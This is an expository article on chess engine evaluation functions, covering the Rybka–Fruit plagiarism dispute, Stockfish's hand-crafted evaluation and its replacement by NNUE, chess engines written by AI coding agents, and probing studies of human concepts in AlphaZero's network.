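The phase is 0 with all the pieces on the board and rises to 256 as they are captured. Watkins found that Rybka penalized doubled pawns in the endgame but not in the opening. If the endgame penalty were 20 points, Rybka would deduct 5 points at phase 64 and 10 at phase 128. Berliner had wanted this kind of gradual change.

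### What a 74 percent overlap can show

Riis objected that the scores were subjective and that another group of experts might have chosen different ones. He also argued that Watkins had measured shared formulas, which any programmer may use, and not shared code. His example was the bonus for a rook on the seventh rank.

Watkins answered that programmers can implement even this rule in different ways. Some programs always give the bonus, while others require an enemy pawn on the seventh rank or the enemy king on the eighth. Some add more for two rooks, or for a rook and queen together. Fruit and Rybka both checked for the pawn first and then for the king. One such match proves little, but Watkins based his argument on about 20 of them.

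Twenty matches are stronger evidence when programmers' choices vary more. If ten features each have two equally popular definitions, two independent programs will agree on nine or more features about 1 percent of the time. But if 90 percent of programmers prefer the same definition of each feature, two independent programs will agree on any one feature with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on nine or more about 44 percent of the time. Watkins used the other programs to find out which case was closer to the truth. If everyone had made the same obvious choices, all the pairs would have had high overlaps.

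Whittington thought this missed an important difference between programs. A new program usually starts with the simplest version of each idea, and its author refines them over the years, so two young programs will look alike. Fruit and Rybka both measured mobility by counting squares for knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Hyatt listed many alternatives, such as ignoring squares that enemy pawns attack or giving more weight to the centre. Cray Blitz had given every square an "interest" value, higher near the enemy king or in the path of a passed pawn. Still, counting squares is an obvious way to begin, and a programmer who does it for one piece will probably do it for all four.

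A rough calculation shows how much these objections could lower the overlap. Fruit and Rybka have 61 features in total across both lists, so an overlap of 74 percent is about 45 points. If mobility contributed a full match for each of the four pieces, removing it takes 8 points from both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves 37/53, or 70 percent. Also giving no credit for rooks on open and semi-open files or for the bishop pair bonus lowers the overlap to 64 percent, still well above 44. Watkins had scored the bishop pair at 0.3, but Schröder thought the score should be zero because Fruit counted the bishops while Rybka used a table. The other pairs would change too, and critics could challenge more features, but a few generous scores don't explain the gap.

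Watkins calculated that the Fruit–Rybka overlap was 6 to 8 standard deviations from the rest, in a group of about 30 pairs, and put the odds of that happening by chance at less than one in a million. That estimate seems too precise, because the scores involve judgement and the same program appears in several pairs. Pure coincidence was hardly in question anyway, since Rajlich had acknowledged reading Fruit's code. The dispute was over how much a programmer may take from someone else's work before the new program stops being original.

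The tables that give each type of piece a value on each square are stronger evidence. Fruit calculated them with about 50 lines of code. Watkins found that he could produce Rybka's tables by changing 17 or 18 numbers and four to six lines in that code. No other program he examined came so close. Rajlich could have tuned the numbers and still kept Fruit's way of generating the tables.

### The 2011 decision and the FIDE ruling

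On 28 June 2011, ICGA president David Levy announced the result in *Rybka Disqualified and Banned from World Computer Chess Championships*. The association found that Rajlich had plagiarised Fruit and Crafty and had broken its rule that entries must be original and name any other authors. It took away Rybka's four titles and banned Rajlich for life. Of the 34 people on the investigating panel, 16 voted guilty and none voted not guilty. The case also relied on other evidence, including large blocks of Crafty's code in versions of Rybka from before 1.0 Beta. Rajlich declined several invitations to present a defence.

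Rajlich and Whittington complained to the ethics commission of FIDE, the international chess federation. Chess for All Ages' *The Rybka* (2015) quotes part of the commission's ruling, made in 2014 and delivered in 2015. The commission found that the lifetime ban had no clear basis in the ICGA's statutes and that Rajlich had lacked sufficient procedural guarantees. It gave the ICGA a warning and invited it to change its statutes. According to a participant in the forum thread *FIDE Ethics Commission ruling on ICGA/Rybka complaint*, the commission considered the plagiarism question outside its remit.

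### Whether strong programs have to agree

Schröder had signed the complaint against Rybka but later rejected the comparison. He argued that programmers have few real choices, because bad values make a program play badly and the need for speed leads to similar code. He thought that Watkins should have included the best programs of 2005, such as Shredder, Junior, Fritz and Hiarcs, and that these would have shown much more overlap. Riis also pointed out that the comparison programs were relatively weak.

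This is a reasonable objection, since bad choices by some authors may explain why weak programs differ. Watkins's best reply was to compare three versions of Rybka. Version 2.3.2a had an evaluation function based on Fruit's. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, rewrote it for Rybka 3 with far more chess knowledge, and Rybka 4 went back to a lighter function that was less like Fruit's. All three were among the strongest programs of their time, so strength did not require one particular list of features.

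Different choices can also produce almost equal strength. Rajlich claimed that any reasonable set of piece-square tables would change a program's rating by no more than 1 Elo point. Watkins doubted this, but the only figure he could cite was Hyatt's finding that removing Crafty's bishop table lowered its rating by 6 points. Detecting a difference that small takes thousands of games, so programmers could easily keep different tables for years without learning whose were better.

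Schröder later devised a test that avoids scoring features by hand. According to the Rebel website, the test limits the search to one move and counts how often two programs choose the same move in 8,238 positions. In one set of results, Fruit 2.1 chose the same move as Strelka 2, which Rajlich had called a clone of Rybka 1.0 Beta, 71 percent of the time. Neither matched any of five versions of Crafty more than 60 percent of the time. This supports Watkins's finding that Fruit and Rybka were unusually close, although the test can't distinguish similar features from similar weights.

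The same results show how much one programmer's choices can change between versions. Crafty 20.13 and Crafty 25.1 chose the same move only 48 percent of the time, less often than Crafty 25.1 and Fruit did.

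## Stockfish's hand-crafted evaluation and its removal in 2023

From 2013, volunteers ran test games for Stockfish on their own computers. This gave its developers enough games to learn which of two rules for open files, for example, was better, which a programmer working alone could rarely do. Over the next seven years they built what was probably the most refined hand-crafted evaluation with public code. In August 2020 they added a small neural network that scored positions better, and in July 2023 they deleted the hand-crafted code.

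### Ten terms and two scores

The developers call the hand-crafted version the classical evaluation. In Stockfish 12, released in 2020, its main source file had almost 1,100 lines. A code excerpt on a University of Vermont page lists the terms in its middlegame score:

| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Piece values | the pieces each side has left |
| Square tables | how good each piece's square usually is |
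| Imbalance | combinations of pieces, such as having both bishops |
| Pawns | isolated, backward and doubled pawns, and pawns that support each other |
| Pieces | details such as a rook on an open file or a bishop behind its own pawns |
| Mobility | how many useful squares each piece attacks |
| Threats | attacks on undefended or more valuable pieces |
| Passed pawns | how far they have advanced and what is in their way |
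| Space | safe squares in the centre of a player's own side |
| King | the pawn shelter and the enemy's attack |

Shannon would have recognised nearly all of these headings. Most later work went into the conditions under each heading and their numerical values.

The square tables are the simplest part of the evaluation. Towards Data Science's *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2* illustrates them with a position from a game between Kasparov and Topalov, in which Black's king has been driven to a5. The middlegame table gives a king on a5 a lower value than one on g8, where it would normally be safe. The tables for pieces are symmetric from left to right, but pawns have separate values on all eight files.

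The space term is consistent with Walter Browne's remark to Friedel that some squares don't count. It covers only the four central files on a player's second, third and fourth ranks, leaves out squares that enemy pawns attack, and can count a square twice if it lies behind one of the player's own pawns. The result counts for more when the player has more pieces to fit into the space. But the code starts from the same 12 squares in every position, while Browne chose the important squares for each position.

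Like Fruit and Rybka, Stockfish keeps separate middlegame and endgame totals and blends them according to the pieces left. It uses 128 steps for this, compared with 256 in Fruit and Rybka and 24 in the small teaching program in Chessprogramming wiki's *CPW-Engine eval*. Stockfish also reduces the endgame total when the side that is ahead will find it hard to win, for example with bishops of opposite colours, which Deep Thought 2 could not recognise. It moves the score towards zero as the game approaches the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

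### A king in danger, with Stockfish's numbers

To evaluate king safety, Stockfish 12 first adds up a danger total for each king. Among the largest contributions are safe checks, which are checks the enemy could give without simply losing the checking piece. One safe check adds 792 for a knight, 645 for a bishop, 1,084 for a rook and 772 for a queen, and the figure is higher if the same kind of piece has several. Weak squares near the king also add to the total. If the attacker has no queen, the total falls by 873.

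If D is greater than 100, the king's owner loses D²/4096 points in the middlegame score and D/16 in the endgame score. Leaving out all the other contributions, and rounding down as the program does, gives these penalties:

| The attacker has | D | Middlegame penalty | Endgame penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe knight check | 792 | 153 | 49 |
| A safe rook check | 1,084 | 286 | 67 |
| Both | 1,876 | 859 | 117 |
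| Both, but no queen | 1,003 | 245 | 62 |

The points are Stockfish's own units, and a pawn is worth a little over 200 of them. In the middlegame, the penalties for the two checks taken separately would add up to 153 + 286 = 439 points. The penalty for both together is 859, or about four pawns, because the formula squares the total. Halfway between the middlegame and the endgame, the penalty is (859 + 117)/2 = 488. Exchanging queens removes more than two thirds of the middlegame penalty, so this part of the evaluation strongly favors an exchange when the program's own king is in trouble.

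A chess teacher could explain that attackers are more dangerous together and that the queen matters most, but it is harder to explain why a rook's check should count for more than a queen's. Part of the reason is probably that the 873 points already account for the queen, so the value of her checks can be lower. The terms overlap, as in GNU Chess, and no single number measures how dangerous a queen is. Stockfish's developers didn't need to work out the right number from chess principles because they could test different ones.

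### How Fishtest accepts or rejects a change

Programmers normally check code with unit tests, which run a small part of a program and compare its output with the correct answer. *Chess Engines* (Chess for All Ages, 2015) quotes a talk explaining why this doesn't work for chess strategy. A test can confirm that a move is legal or isn't terrible, but nobody knows the correct move in a strategic position, so the test has no right answer to compare with the program's choice. Stockfish's developers compare game results instead.

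Stockfish's developers test changes with Fishtest, a system that Gary Linscott wrote in 2013. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish*, its model was SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to look for signs of alien life in radio signals. Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* explains the procedure. A developer submits a change, such as a new feature or a new weight. Each volunteer's computer downloads the current Stockfish and the changed version, compiles both, plays a batch of games between them and sends the results to a server. The server stops the test when the results are statistically clear.

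Most tests use a sequential probability ratio test, which has no fixed number of games. The developers choose two hypotheses, for example that a change gains nothing and that it gains 5 Elo points. After each batch, the server calculates how much better the second hypothesis explains the results so far:

LLR = Σ ln(probability of the result if the gain is 5 / probability if it is 0)

With a 5 percent risk of error in each direction, the test accepts the change when this total reaches ln 19 ≈ 2.94 and rejects it when the total falls to −2.94.

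If there are no draws, a gain of 5 points means winning 50.7 percent of the games, so each win adds ln(0.507/0.5) ≈ 0.0143 and each loss subtracts about 0.0145. To pass, the changed version needs about 212 more wins than losses after 1,000 games, or about 277 after 10,000. It fails if it has about 197 more losses than wins after 1,000 games, or about 133 after 10,000.

A fixed-length test with the same error rates would take about 52,000 games. The sequential test takes about 26,000 on average if the true gain is 0 or 5 points, and a change that weakens the engine by 20 points usually fails after about 3,200. This saves a lot of time if most ideas are bad.

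A change normally has to pass a test at a short time limit and then another at a longer one, as Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes for new networks. The second test also makes it less likely that a useless change gets through by luck. If one useless change in 20 passes a single test, only about one in 400 passes both.

According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, one processor core plays four short games in about two minutes. At that rate, the 12,400 games needed to detect a gain of 5 points take one core a little over four days, or 1,000 cores about six minutes. A similar test with Stanback's program in 1987 would have taken 12 years.

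Writing an evaluation function was still trial and error, but a failed attempt now wasted little effort. Anyone could submit a rule to try, even without being able to explain why it should work. Between version 9 (February 2018) and version 11 (January 2020), Stockfish gained 75 points at the shortest time limit on the Computer Chess Index (2026), through improvements to both search and evaluation.

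Fishtest can't easily expose a weakness that both versions being tested share, the same problem Gomboc had with Crafty's blocked-pawn penalty. People also still had to think of each new feature to test, and by 2020 they had been adding features to Stockfish for many years.

### A network that updates instead of recalculating

NNUE stands for efficiently updatable neural network, with the initials reversed. Programmers first used it in shogi. A neural network is a formula with many weights, arranged in layers, which are set automatically during training. Most networks of useful size are too slow for an engine that scores millions of positions a second. NNUE avoids this by putting nearly all its weights in the first layer, where the program can reuse most of the calculation from one position to the next.

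The inputs to Stockfish's first network were facts such as "White's king is on g1 and there is a white knight on f3." Each input is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it isn't. The king and the other piece can each be on any of 64 squares, and the other piece can be any of ten kinds (five of each colour, leaving out the kings), which makes 64 × 64 × 10 = 40,960 inputs. A second set of the same size describes the pieces in relation to Black's king. No input represents an open file, a weak pawn or a safe check.

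At most 30 inputs in each set are 1, because a game starts with 30 pieces besides the kings. Each input has 256 weights, and the first layer adds up the weights of all the inputs that are 1, giving 256 totals for each king. If the knight moves from f3 to e5, one input in each set changes to 0 and another changes to 1. The program subtracts the weights for f3 from the totals and adds those for e5. This takes 2 × 256 = 512 additions and subtractions per set, while recalculating the totals with 30 pieces on the board would take 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions.

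A capture changes three inputs, because the captured piece also disappears. A king move takes the most computation. Every input in that king's set depends on where the king is, so the program has to add up the whole set again.

The network then replaces any negative total with zero, caps the large ones and passes the results through two small layers of 32 units each to get a single score. The cutoff at zero lets the network represent conditions. Suppose a total starts at −0.5, and a queen and a knight near the enemy king each add 0.4. With only one of them there, the total is −0.1 and counts as zero, but with both it is 0.3. Stockfish's programmers had to square D to get this kind of effect, while a network can learn it from examples.

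Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* states that training used the scores of millions of positions searched to a moderate depth. If a search scores a position at +0.6 and the network gives it +0.2, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the network's score. This resembles Texel tuning, but a search score is a much more specific label than the result of a game. The network learns to predict, without searching, the score that a search several moves deep would give.

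Those searches needed an evaluation function. Before the network existed, Stockfish had only the classical one, so the first training scores presumably came largely from it. If so, the network learned some of the human knowledge written into the code it replaced. *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived wiki page, describes the networks of 2020 as the product of learning both from given scores and from play.

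Scoring a position with the network took longer, and Stockfish's search speed fell by about half. Programmers had spent decades weighing each new feature against the search depth they would lose by adding it, and here the better evaluation easily made up for the lost speed. In the developers' first large tests, the version with the network was ahead by 93 Elo points after 60,000 games, and by 89 points after 40,000 longer games with eight processor threads.

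### Three years from arrival to removal

The classical evaluation remained in Stockfish for almost three years after the network arrived:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 6 August 2020 | The developers add the network to Stockfish's main code, switched off by default |
| Later in August 2020 | A combination of network and classical evaluation becomes the default |
| 2 September 2020 | Stockfish 12, the first release with the network |
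| 30 June 2023 | Stockfish 16, which still contains the classical evaluation |
| 11 July 2023 | The developers remove the classical evaluation from the development version |
| 24 February 2024 | Stockfish 16.1, the first release without it |

Soszynski gives the July date in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*. The removal came 11 days after the release of Stockfish 16, and the Stockfish announcement for 16.1 lists it as a change in that version. Some pages, including one on the Chessprogramming wiki, wrongly place it in Stockfish 16.

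Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12 was about 130 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 11. It used its neural network when material was fairly even and the classical evaluation when one side was far ahead. Because the classical evaluation was faster, this combination worked as a form of lazy evaluation, and it gained about 20 Elo points in 2020.

The developers then kept improving the network but stopped working on the classical evaluation. The gap between the two grew from about 90 points to about 250, so a version with only the classical evaluation would score about 19 percent against one with the network. In the same forum thread, Krik reported removing the network from Stockfish 16 and finding that in blitz games it was 30 to 40 points stronger than the last version before the network, and still among the top 14 or 15 engines. The classical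 evaluation had barely changed, so most of that gain must have come from better search.

Stockfish's developers explained the removal in *Remove classical evaluation*, the note that accompanied the change. They had kept the code partly because they thought it might suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it had done neither. They called it "probably the best of its class" but saw little reason to maintain it, since it made up roughly 25 percent of the program and was used only in nearly decided positions.

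Stockfish's developers tested the removal of the hand-crafted evaluation in three runs of 100,000 games each and measured losses of 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo points. These losses are compatible with the 250-point gap because Stockfish was still using the hand-crafted evaluation in only a few positions.

The first result had a margin of error of 1.1 points, whereas the formula for independent games gives about 1.5 for a match with 49 percent draws. The margin is smaller because Fishtest plays each opening twice with the colours reversed and treats the two games as a pair, so an opening that favours White helps both versions equally. Here, the pairing reduces the margin almost as much as doubling the number of games would.

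The developers hoped that the removal would encourage work on a faster, less accurate network for decided positions, and Stockfish 16.1 included one. In September 2023 they also added a formula that counts only material, to save time in some positions. One forum user announced that the classical evaluation was back, but another replied that he had misunderstood the change, which restored only the part that counts pieces.

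### Stockfish in 2026

The current version is Stockfish 19, released on 5 September 2026. The Stockfish announcement reports a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, which came out in January and was up to 46 points ahead of version 17. Stockfish still wins the main engine championships. On the fastest hardware, it can search more than 500 million positions a second, about four times Deep Blue's average in 1997.

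Independent ratings show somewhat smaller gains. The Computer Chess Index puts version 18 ahead of version 17 by 31 points at its shortest time limit and 10 at the next. It puts version 18 ahead of version 11, the last release with only a hand-crafted evaluation, by 395 points at the shortest limit and 225 at the longest. Versions 16 and 16.1 have nearly identical ratings, so removing the hand-crafted evaluation had no visible effect.

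The training scores no longer depend on the classical evaluation. The developers began working with the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned from its own games, and in the announcement of Stockfish 14 they credited that work as one of two major improvements to the network. They trained Stockfish 18 on more than 100 billion positions with scores from Leela and version 19 on hundreds of billions, compared with the 868 games that Deep Thought's team had used.

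People still choose some of the features. Version 18 added inputs for threats. The note accompanying that change, which Pohl quotes in *Stockfish TI is coming*, describes them as pairs of pieces on particular squares, such as a white knight on f3 attacking a black pawn on e5. Version 19 removed some of these as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. The classical evaluation also had headings for threats and pawn structure.

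Developers no longer have to decide what a threat is worth or when a pair of pawns is weak. They only decide which facts to make easy for the network to use, then use Fishtest to check whether the new inputs helped, as they once did for rules about rooks.

### What the old terms could explain

Some users objected to the removal because they wanted to learn from Stockfish. ZamChess, in *Bad idea of the community*, quotes a post by Andrea Manza, who works on the Stockfish-based engine ShashChess. Manza accepted that the network was stronger but called it a black box that combined thousands of unknown factors. The classical evaluation, he wrote, had about a dozen factors that matched those in traditional strategy books, and a program could turn each of them on or off. He argued that a player could compare the two evaluations to see how far human principles applied and where the "inhuman" began.

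He also wanted the old terms for building weaker opponents. Stockfish can limit its strength, but he thought it did this by making random mistakes more often, unlike a weaker human. A program with adjustable terms could instead be set to neglect its king or overvalue its bishops, as many club players do.

The main reply, from syzygy (2023) in the forum thread, was that Stockfish's goal was to be strong and that people who wanted the classical evaluation could run an older version. The official program had never let users change the classical weights, so anyone who wanted to change them already needed a modified copy, and its maintainer could keep the old code. The developers had also stopped improving the classical evaluation, so a new version would have had the same one as an old version.

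The ShashChess developer, posting as amchess (2023), answered that if only strength mattered, Stockfish's developers should also remove the option to limit it. syzygy agreed that this option could go, but pointed out that it took much less code than the classical evaluation. He thought removing the evaluation must have been bitter for those who had worked on it, but he found it hard to justify using Fishtest's computing time on code that no longer made Stockfish stronger.

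syzygy was right that nobody lost access to anything. The objection has more force as a point about explanation. The classical evaluation could break its score down by term, so that a learner could see, for example, that Black was ahead in material but behind in king safety. A score of −0.8 from the network doesn't come with reasons of this kind. Researchers have found the breakdown useful too, and some used Stockfish 8's terms to look for human concepts in AlphaZero.

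But the terms explained less than Manza suggested. The total for king safety might depend on a danger figure of 1,876, squared and divided by 4,096, which is not a rule that players learn from strategy books. The score a user sees also comes from a position many moves ahead, so a breakdown of the current position may not explain it. Once the network was choosing the moves, the classical terms could only show how a weaker evaluation would have scored them. Guid's group had found that Crafty's features could not properly describe a bad bishop, even though the program had terms for it. A teacher could start from a list of terms with familiar names, but someone would still have to check that each term matches what players mean by the name.

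### Thirty-four engines written by coding agents

New programs still use hand-crafted evaluation. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) describes 34 chess engines that AI coding agents wrote between February and April 2026. A coding agent is a language model that can write, run and correct programs on a user's computer. Acher used two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He could report errors or ask for a stronger engine, but he did not suggest chess features or algorithms. The engines are written in 17 languages, including COBOL, the typesetting language TeX and Brainfuck, which has only eight commands.

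The agents had no chess instructions, but the models behind them had evidently learned much about chess programming in training. Acher and Jézéquel examined 26 quiescence searches. Nineteen used chess programmers' term "stand pat" for the option of not capturing, and eleven used a cutoff of 900 to 950 centipawns that appears in a standard online reference. But the agents do not seem to have copied whole programs. None of the evaluation functions examined used the piece values of Sunfish, a well-known small engine, or those in the reference's simplified evaluation.

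Nearly all the engines counted material and used piece-square tables. About half of those in mainstream languages also had terms for pawn structure and king safety and blended middlegame and endgame scores in some way. A search of the files found NNUE in only one engine. These counts come mostly from matching words in the code and documentation, which can make an evaluation look more complete than it is. When Acher and Jézéquel read a sample of the evaluation functions, they found a fully developed blend in only one, from a Ruby engine. An engine written in Lean calculated the value of each square with geometric formulas instead of looking it up in a table.

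The agents therefore reliably produced the standard parts, typically Shannon's material count with piece-square tables and perhaps a few positional terms, but often left out the refinements.

Acher and Jézéquel rated the engines by having them play five opponents with known ratings, at two minutes a game plus one second a move. For the weakest engines, they also used games among the 34. The best engine, written in Java, reached 2096, and a Rust engine reached 1989. The median was between 1400 and 1700, about the level of an ordinary club player. An engine written in the database language SQL was rated 523. Seven engines have no rating from these games, mostly because they were too slow or could not connect to the tournament software.

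One comparison comes close to isolating speed. An agent translated the best Java engine into Rust and COBOL, keeping the same design and essentially the same chess knowledge. The Rust version reached 1922, about 520 points above the COBOL version's 1404. But speed was not enough to make an engine strong. The Ruby engine with the full blend reached 1753, well ahead of two C engines at 1440 and 1402, although it searched only about 20,000 positions a second and the fastest C engine searched 4.2 million. The engines differed in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to the evaluation function.

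The agents also estimated their engines' ratings, usually from games against Stockfish with its strength limited. Most of the estimates were too high, many by 200 to 1,100 points. One engine, written in assembly language, was estimated at 2481, but its rating turned out to be 1403.

Part of the problem was that the agents played too few games, typically 10 to 30 against each opponent. Acher and Jézéquel put the standard error at about 300 points, which seems too high unless the results were very lopsided. For an even score, their formula gives 60 to 110 points, which is still far too much to tell whether a new weight for doubled pawns has helped. But random error should also make some estimates too low, and only three engines turned out stronger than claimed. When Acher and Jézéquel repeated the original tests for 11 engines, nine came within 150 points of the original claim, and the new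 estimates were still 348 points too high on average.

The larger problem was therefore how the agents had set up the tests. Stockfish's strength-limited settings played below their labelled ratings on the computer the agents used. The setting labelled 2400 played at about 2050, and the one labelled 2600 at about 2150, so an engine that matched the 2400 setting was overrated by about 350 points. The gaps in strength between settings were also smaller than the labels suggested, which made small improvements look large. Many games allowed only 50 to 200 milliseconds per move, which favoured engines with a shallow, fixed-depth search.

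The agents used these estimates to decide which changes to keep and when to stop, so they often stopped too early. One of the few accurate estimates came from an agent that wrote its engine in Rocq, a language for mathematical proofs. The agent ran 100 games against each of three Stockfish settings, chosen to be close to the engine's strength, and estimated its rating at 1500. The panel gave 1499, although a later calculation that included games among the 34 engines lowered this to 1315.

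## Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's learned evaluation

Stockfish's first networks probably inherited some human chess knowledge from the engine's hand-crafted evaluation. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and random weights, and it learned entirely from games against itself. If its network contains something like king safety, the concept is probably useful for judging positions and not just a human habit.

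Researchers at DeepMind and Google worked with Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They found many of the concepts that programmers had written by hand into evaluation functions. But a few were missing, and much of the network did not correspond to any concept on their list.

### What AlphaZero learns from

AlphaZero's network receives the squares of all the pieces, now and in the previous seven positions, along with a few facts such as whether each side can still castle. This information passes through 20 layers, each of which computes 16,384 numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. The network then outputs a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and +1, which predicts the result of the game and serves as its evaluation of the position.

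AlphaZero's search uses both outputs to decide which lines to explore. During training, the program played against itself, then adjusted the network to bring the probabilities closer to the moves the search explored most and the value closer to the game's result. Learning from results resembles Texel tuning, except that AlphaZero's developers gave it no evaluation features to weight.

### How a linear probe works

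In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether they could predict human concepts from AlphaZero's activations, which have no labels and reveal little when read directly. They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. They took 13 concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation, including material, mobility, king safety and the total score. Counting separate values for each side and phase of the game brings these to 93. The researchers wrote another 116, such as whether a player has an isolated pawn or controls an open file. They calculated the concepts for positions from 100,000 human games and recorded AlphaZero's activations for the same positions.

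A linear probe predicts a concept from the activations z of one layer:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

This has the same form as Shannon's formula, with activations in place of features. Suppose a layer has three activations and the fitted probe for king safety is 0.4z₁ − 0.2z₃. Here z₂ has zero weight because the probe is sparse, meaning that the fitting method penalises weights and leaves most of them at zero.

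| Position | z₁, z₂, z₃ | Probe's prediction | Stockfish's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1, 4, 2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| C | 0, 2, 3 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| D | 2, 0, 2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The squared errors add up to 0.40. Stockfish's values average 0, and their squared distances from that average add up to 2.24. The usual measure of accuracy is

r² = 1 − 0.40/2.24 ≈ 0.82

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The researchers scaled the results for yes-or-no concepts in the same way, so that random guessing scores 0.

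The probe has to be simple for the test to show what the network has learned. Stockfish calculates king safety from the position alone, so a powerful enough probe could do the same from the squares of the pieces, even if the network had learned nothing. A weighted sum can't do that, so when it succeeds, the network has already done most of the calculation. McGrath and colleagues also ran their probes on the raw input and on an untrained network, where many of the concepts were hard to predict.

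### Which concepts the probes found

| Concept | How well the probes predicted it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after 10 layers |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | High, and rising through the network |
| Whether a player can capture the enemy queen | High |
| Stockfish's threats term | Relatively low, with a peak in an early layer |
| Stockfish's imbalance term (such as having both bishops) | Best in an early layer, then much lower |
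| Number of pawns on the colour of one's own bishop | Low even at its best |

A few concepts scored near zero in every layer. Those with low scores were disproportionately about pawns.

The result for the total score doesn't show that the network contains all of Stockfish's positional terms. Material usually has the largest effect on the total, so a probe that recovered material well and king safety poorly could still have a high r².

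*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives more exact figures for a similar test of AlphaZero. The test measured how often a weighted sum of the network's activations correctly ranked positions by how strongly a concept was present. In a layer near the end of the network, the ranking was right 99 percent of the time for the presence of particular pieces and 92 percent for the strategic themes in a set of test positions, but only 76 percent for Stockfish's evaluation terms. Random weights would be right about half the time.

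A low score can have several causes. Stockfish's threats term combines detecting threats with valuing them. The probes predicted specific threats accurately, so AlphaZero may detect the same threats but value them differently. The sparse probes may also miss information that is spread over many activations. For example, if the network records a capturable queen in the activations for the square it occupies, a probe with few weights will cover only the most common of the 64 squares.

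The number of pawns on the bishop's colour was a poor guide to bad bishops in Guid's study. It may not have been useful to AlphaZero either, but the network may still encode it in a form the probes could not read.

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish's total score. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for this because its quiescence search plays out the captures. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. Because the two programs divide the work between search and evaluation differently, their evaluations should not match exactly even if they rate positions the same way after searching.

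The researchers also used a method that breaks each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using a list of concepts. One pattern in the third layer showed how many enemy pieces could move to each square, much like the levels of control in Deep Blue's mobility table. Most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained, and the probes' accuracy typically stopped rising after about 10 of the 20 layers. The hand-written concepts therefore seem to describe the first half of the network's calculation better than the second.

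### Material first, king safety later

McGrath and colleagues then reversed the test and tried to predict AlphaZero's value from the human concepts:

predicted value = tanh(w₁ × material + w₂ × mobility + w₃ × king safety + … + b)

The function tanh converts any number to a value between −1 and +1. The formula used six Stockfish terms, scaled to the same typical spread so that the researchers could compare their weights. If material had a weight of 0.5 and king safety 0.2, for example, a player one unit ahead in material and one unit behind in king safety would get tanh(0.3) ≈ 0.29.

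They fitted this formula to versions of the network saved at different points during its million training steps. In the version of the study published a year later, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) report that material and space were the first terms with weights clearly different from zero, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially from 32,000. The 2021 version describes space as a minor term that emerged late. Both descriptions can be right if the early weight for space was reliably different from zero but very small. Imbalance hardly mattered at any stage.

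In a separate fit that used only piece counts, the values of the pieces relative to a pawn settled close to the conventional ones after about 128,000 training steps. AlphaZero had therefore learned roughly the same values that Shannon took from chess players.

Kramnik described a similar order of learning before he saw these results, after studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, and it lost all 100 games against the 32,000-step version, which evaluated material well. The 32,000-step version underestimated attacks on its king, and it lost 79 and drew 20 of its 100 games against the 64,000-step version. By 128,000 steps, the program was much better at judging which attacks would succeed.

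The study follows the weights through training but doesn't report how closely the six terms together matched AlphaZero's value. This is a serious gap, because the probes don't measure this either. An r² of 0.75 for Stockfish's total means that AlphaZero's activations contain most of what Stockfish's formula measures. The unexplained later layers suggest that the activations also contain more, and if they contain a great deal more, Stockfish's terms would predict AlphaZero's judgement badly.

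Separate training runs of AlphaZero produced different preferences. Grandmasters consider two of Black's replies to the Ruy Lopez about equally good. Two of four trained networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave the other reply more than 85 percent. But human chess concepts appeared in much the same way when the researchers repeated the probes on a second network.

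### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe can show that a concept is predictable from the network's activations, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues state that their method measures correlation, not causation. The probe may also have found something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. For example, kings tend to be in more danger while the queens are on the board, so a probe for king safety could do fairly well by detecting queens.

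It is hard to test how a concept affects the evaluation by changing it in a position, because concepts rarely change one at a time. Suppose Black's queen is shielding the black king from a white rook that could capture the queen. Moving the queen off the line would remove the threat to it but put the king in check, so any change in the evaluation could come from either the removed threat or the check.

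Schut and colleagues changed the activations instead. For each strategic theme, they used 100 test positions to find the direction in the activations that went with it. They then pushed the activations slightly further in that direction and let the network finish its calculation. AlphaZero's network chose the correct moves more often, and the improvement was largest for the directions that had identified their themes most accurately. This is evidence that the network uses this kind of information to choose moves. But the experiment did not cover Stockfish's terms or test AlphaZero's value output.

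### Safety and attack in the last layers

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tracked Stockfish 8's concepts through the layers of another self-taught network, from Leela Chess Zero. They stopped the network's calculation after each of its 15 layers to see which move it would have chosen at that point.

Without search, the network would play at a rating of 609 after the first layer, 1,082 after the eleventh and 2,268 after the last, so most of its strength came from the last four layers. AlphaZero's network has a different design, but if it works similarly, much of its strength comes from the layers after the point where human concepts stop becoming easier to predict.

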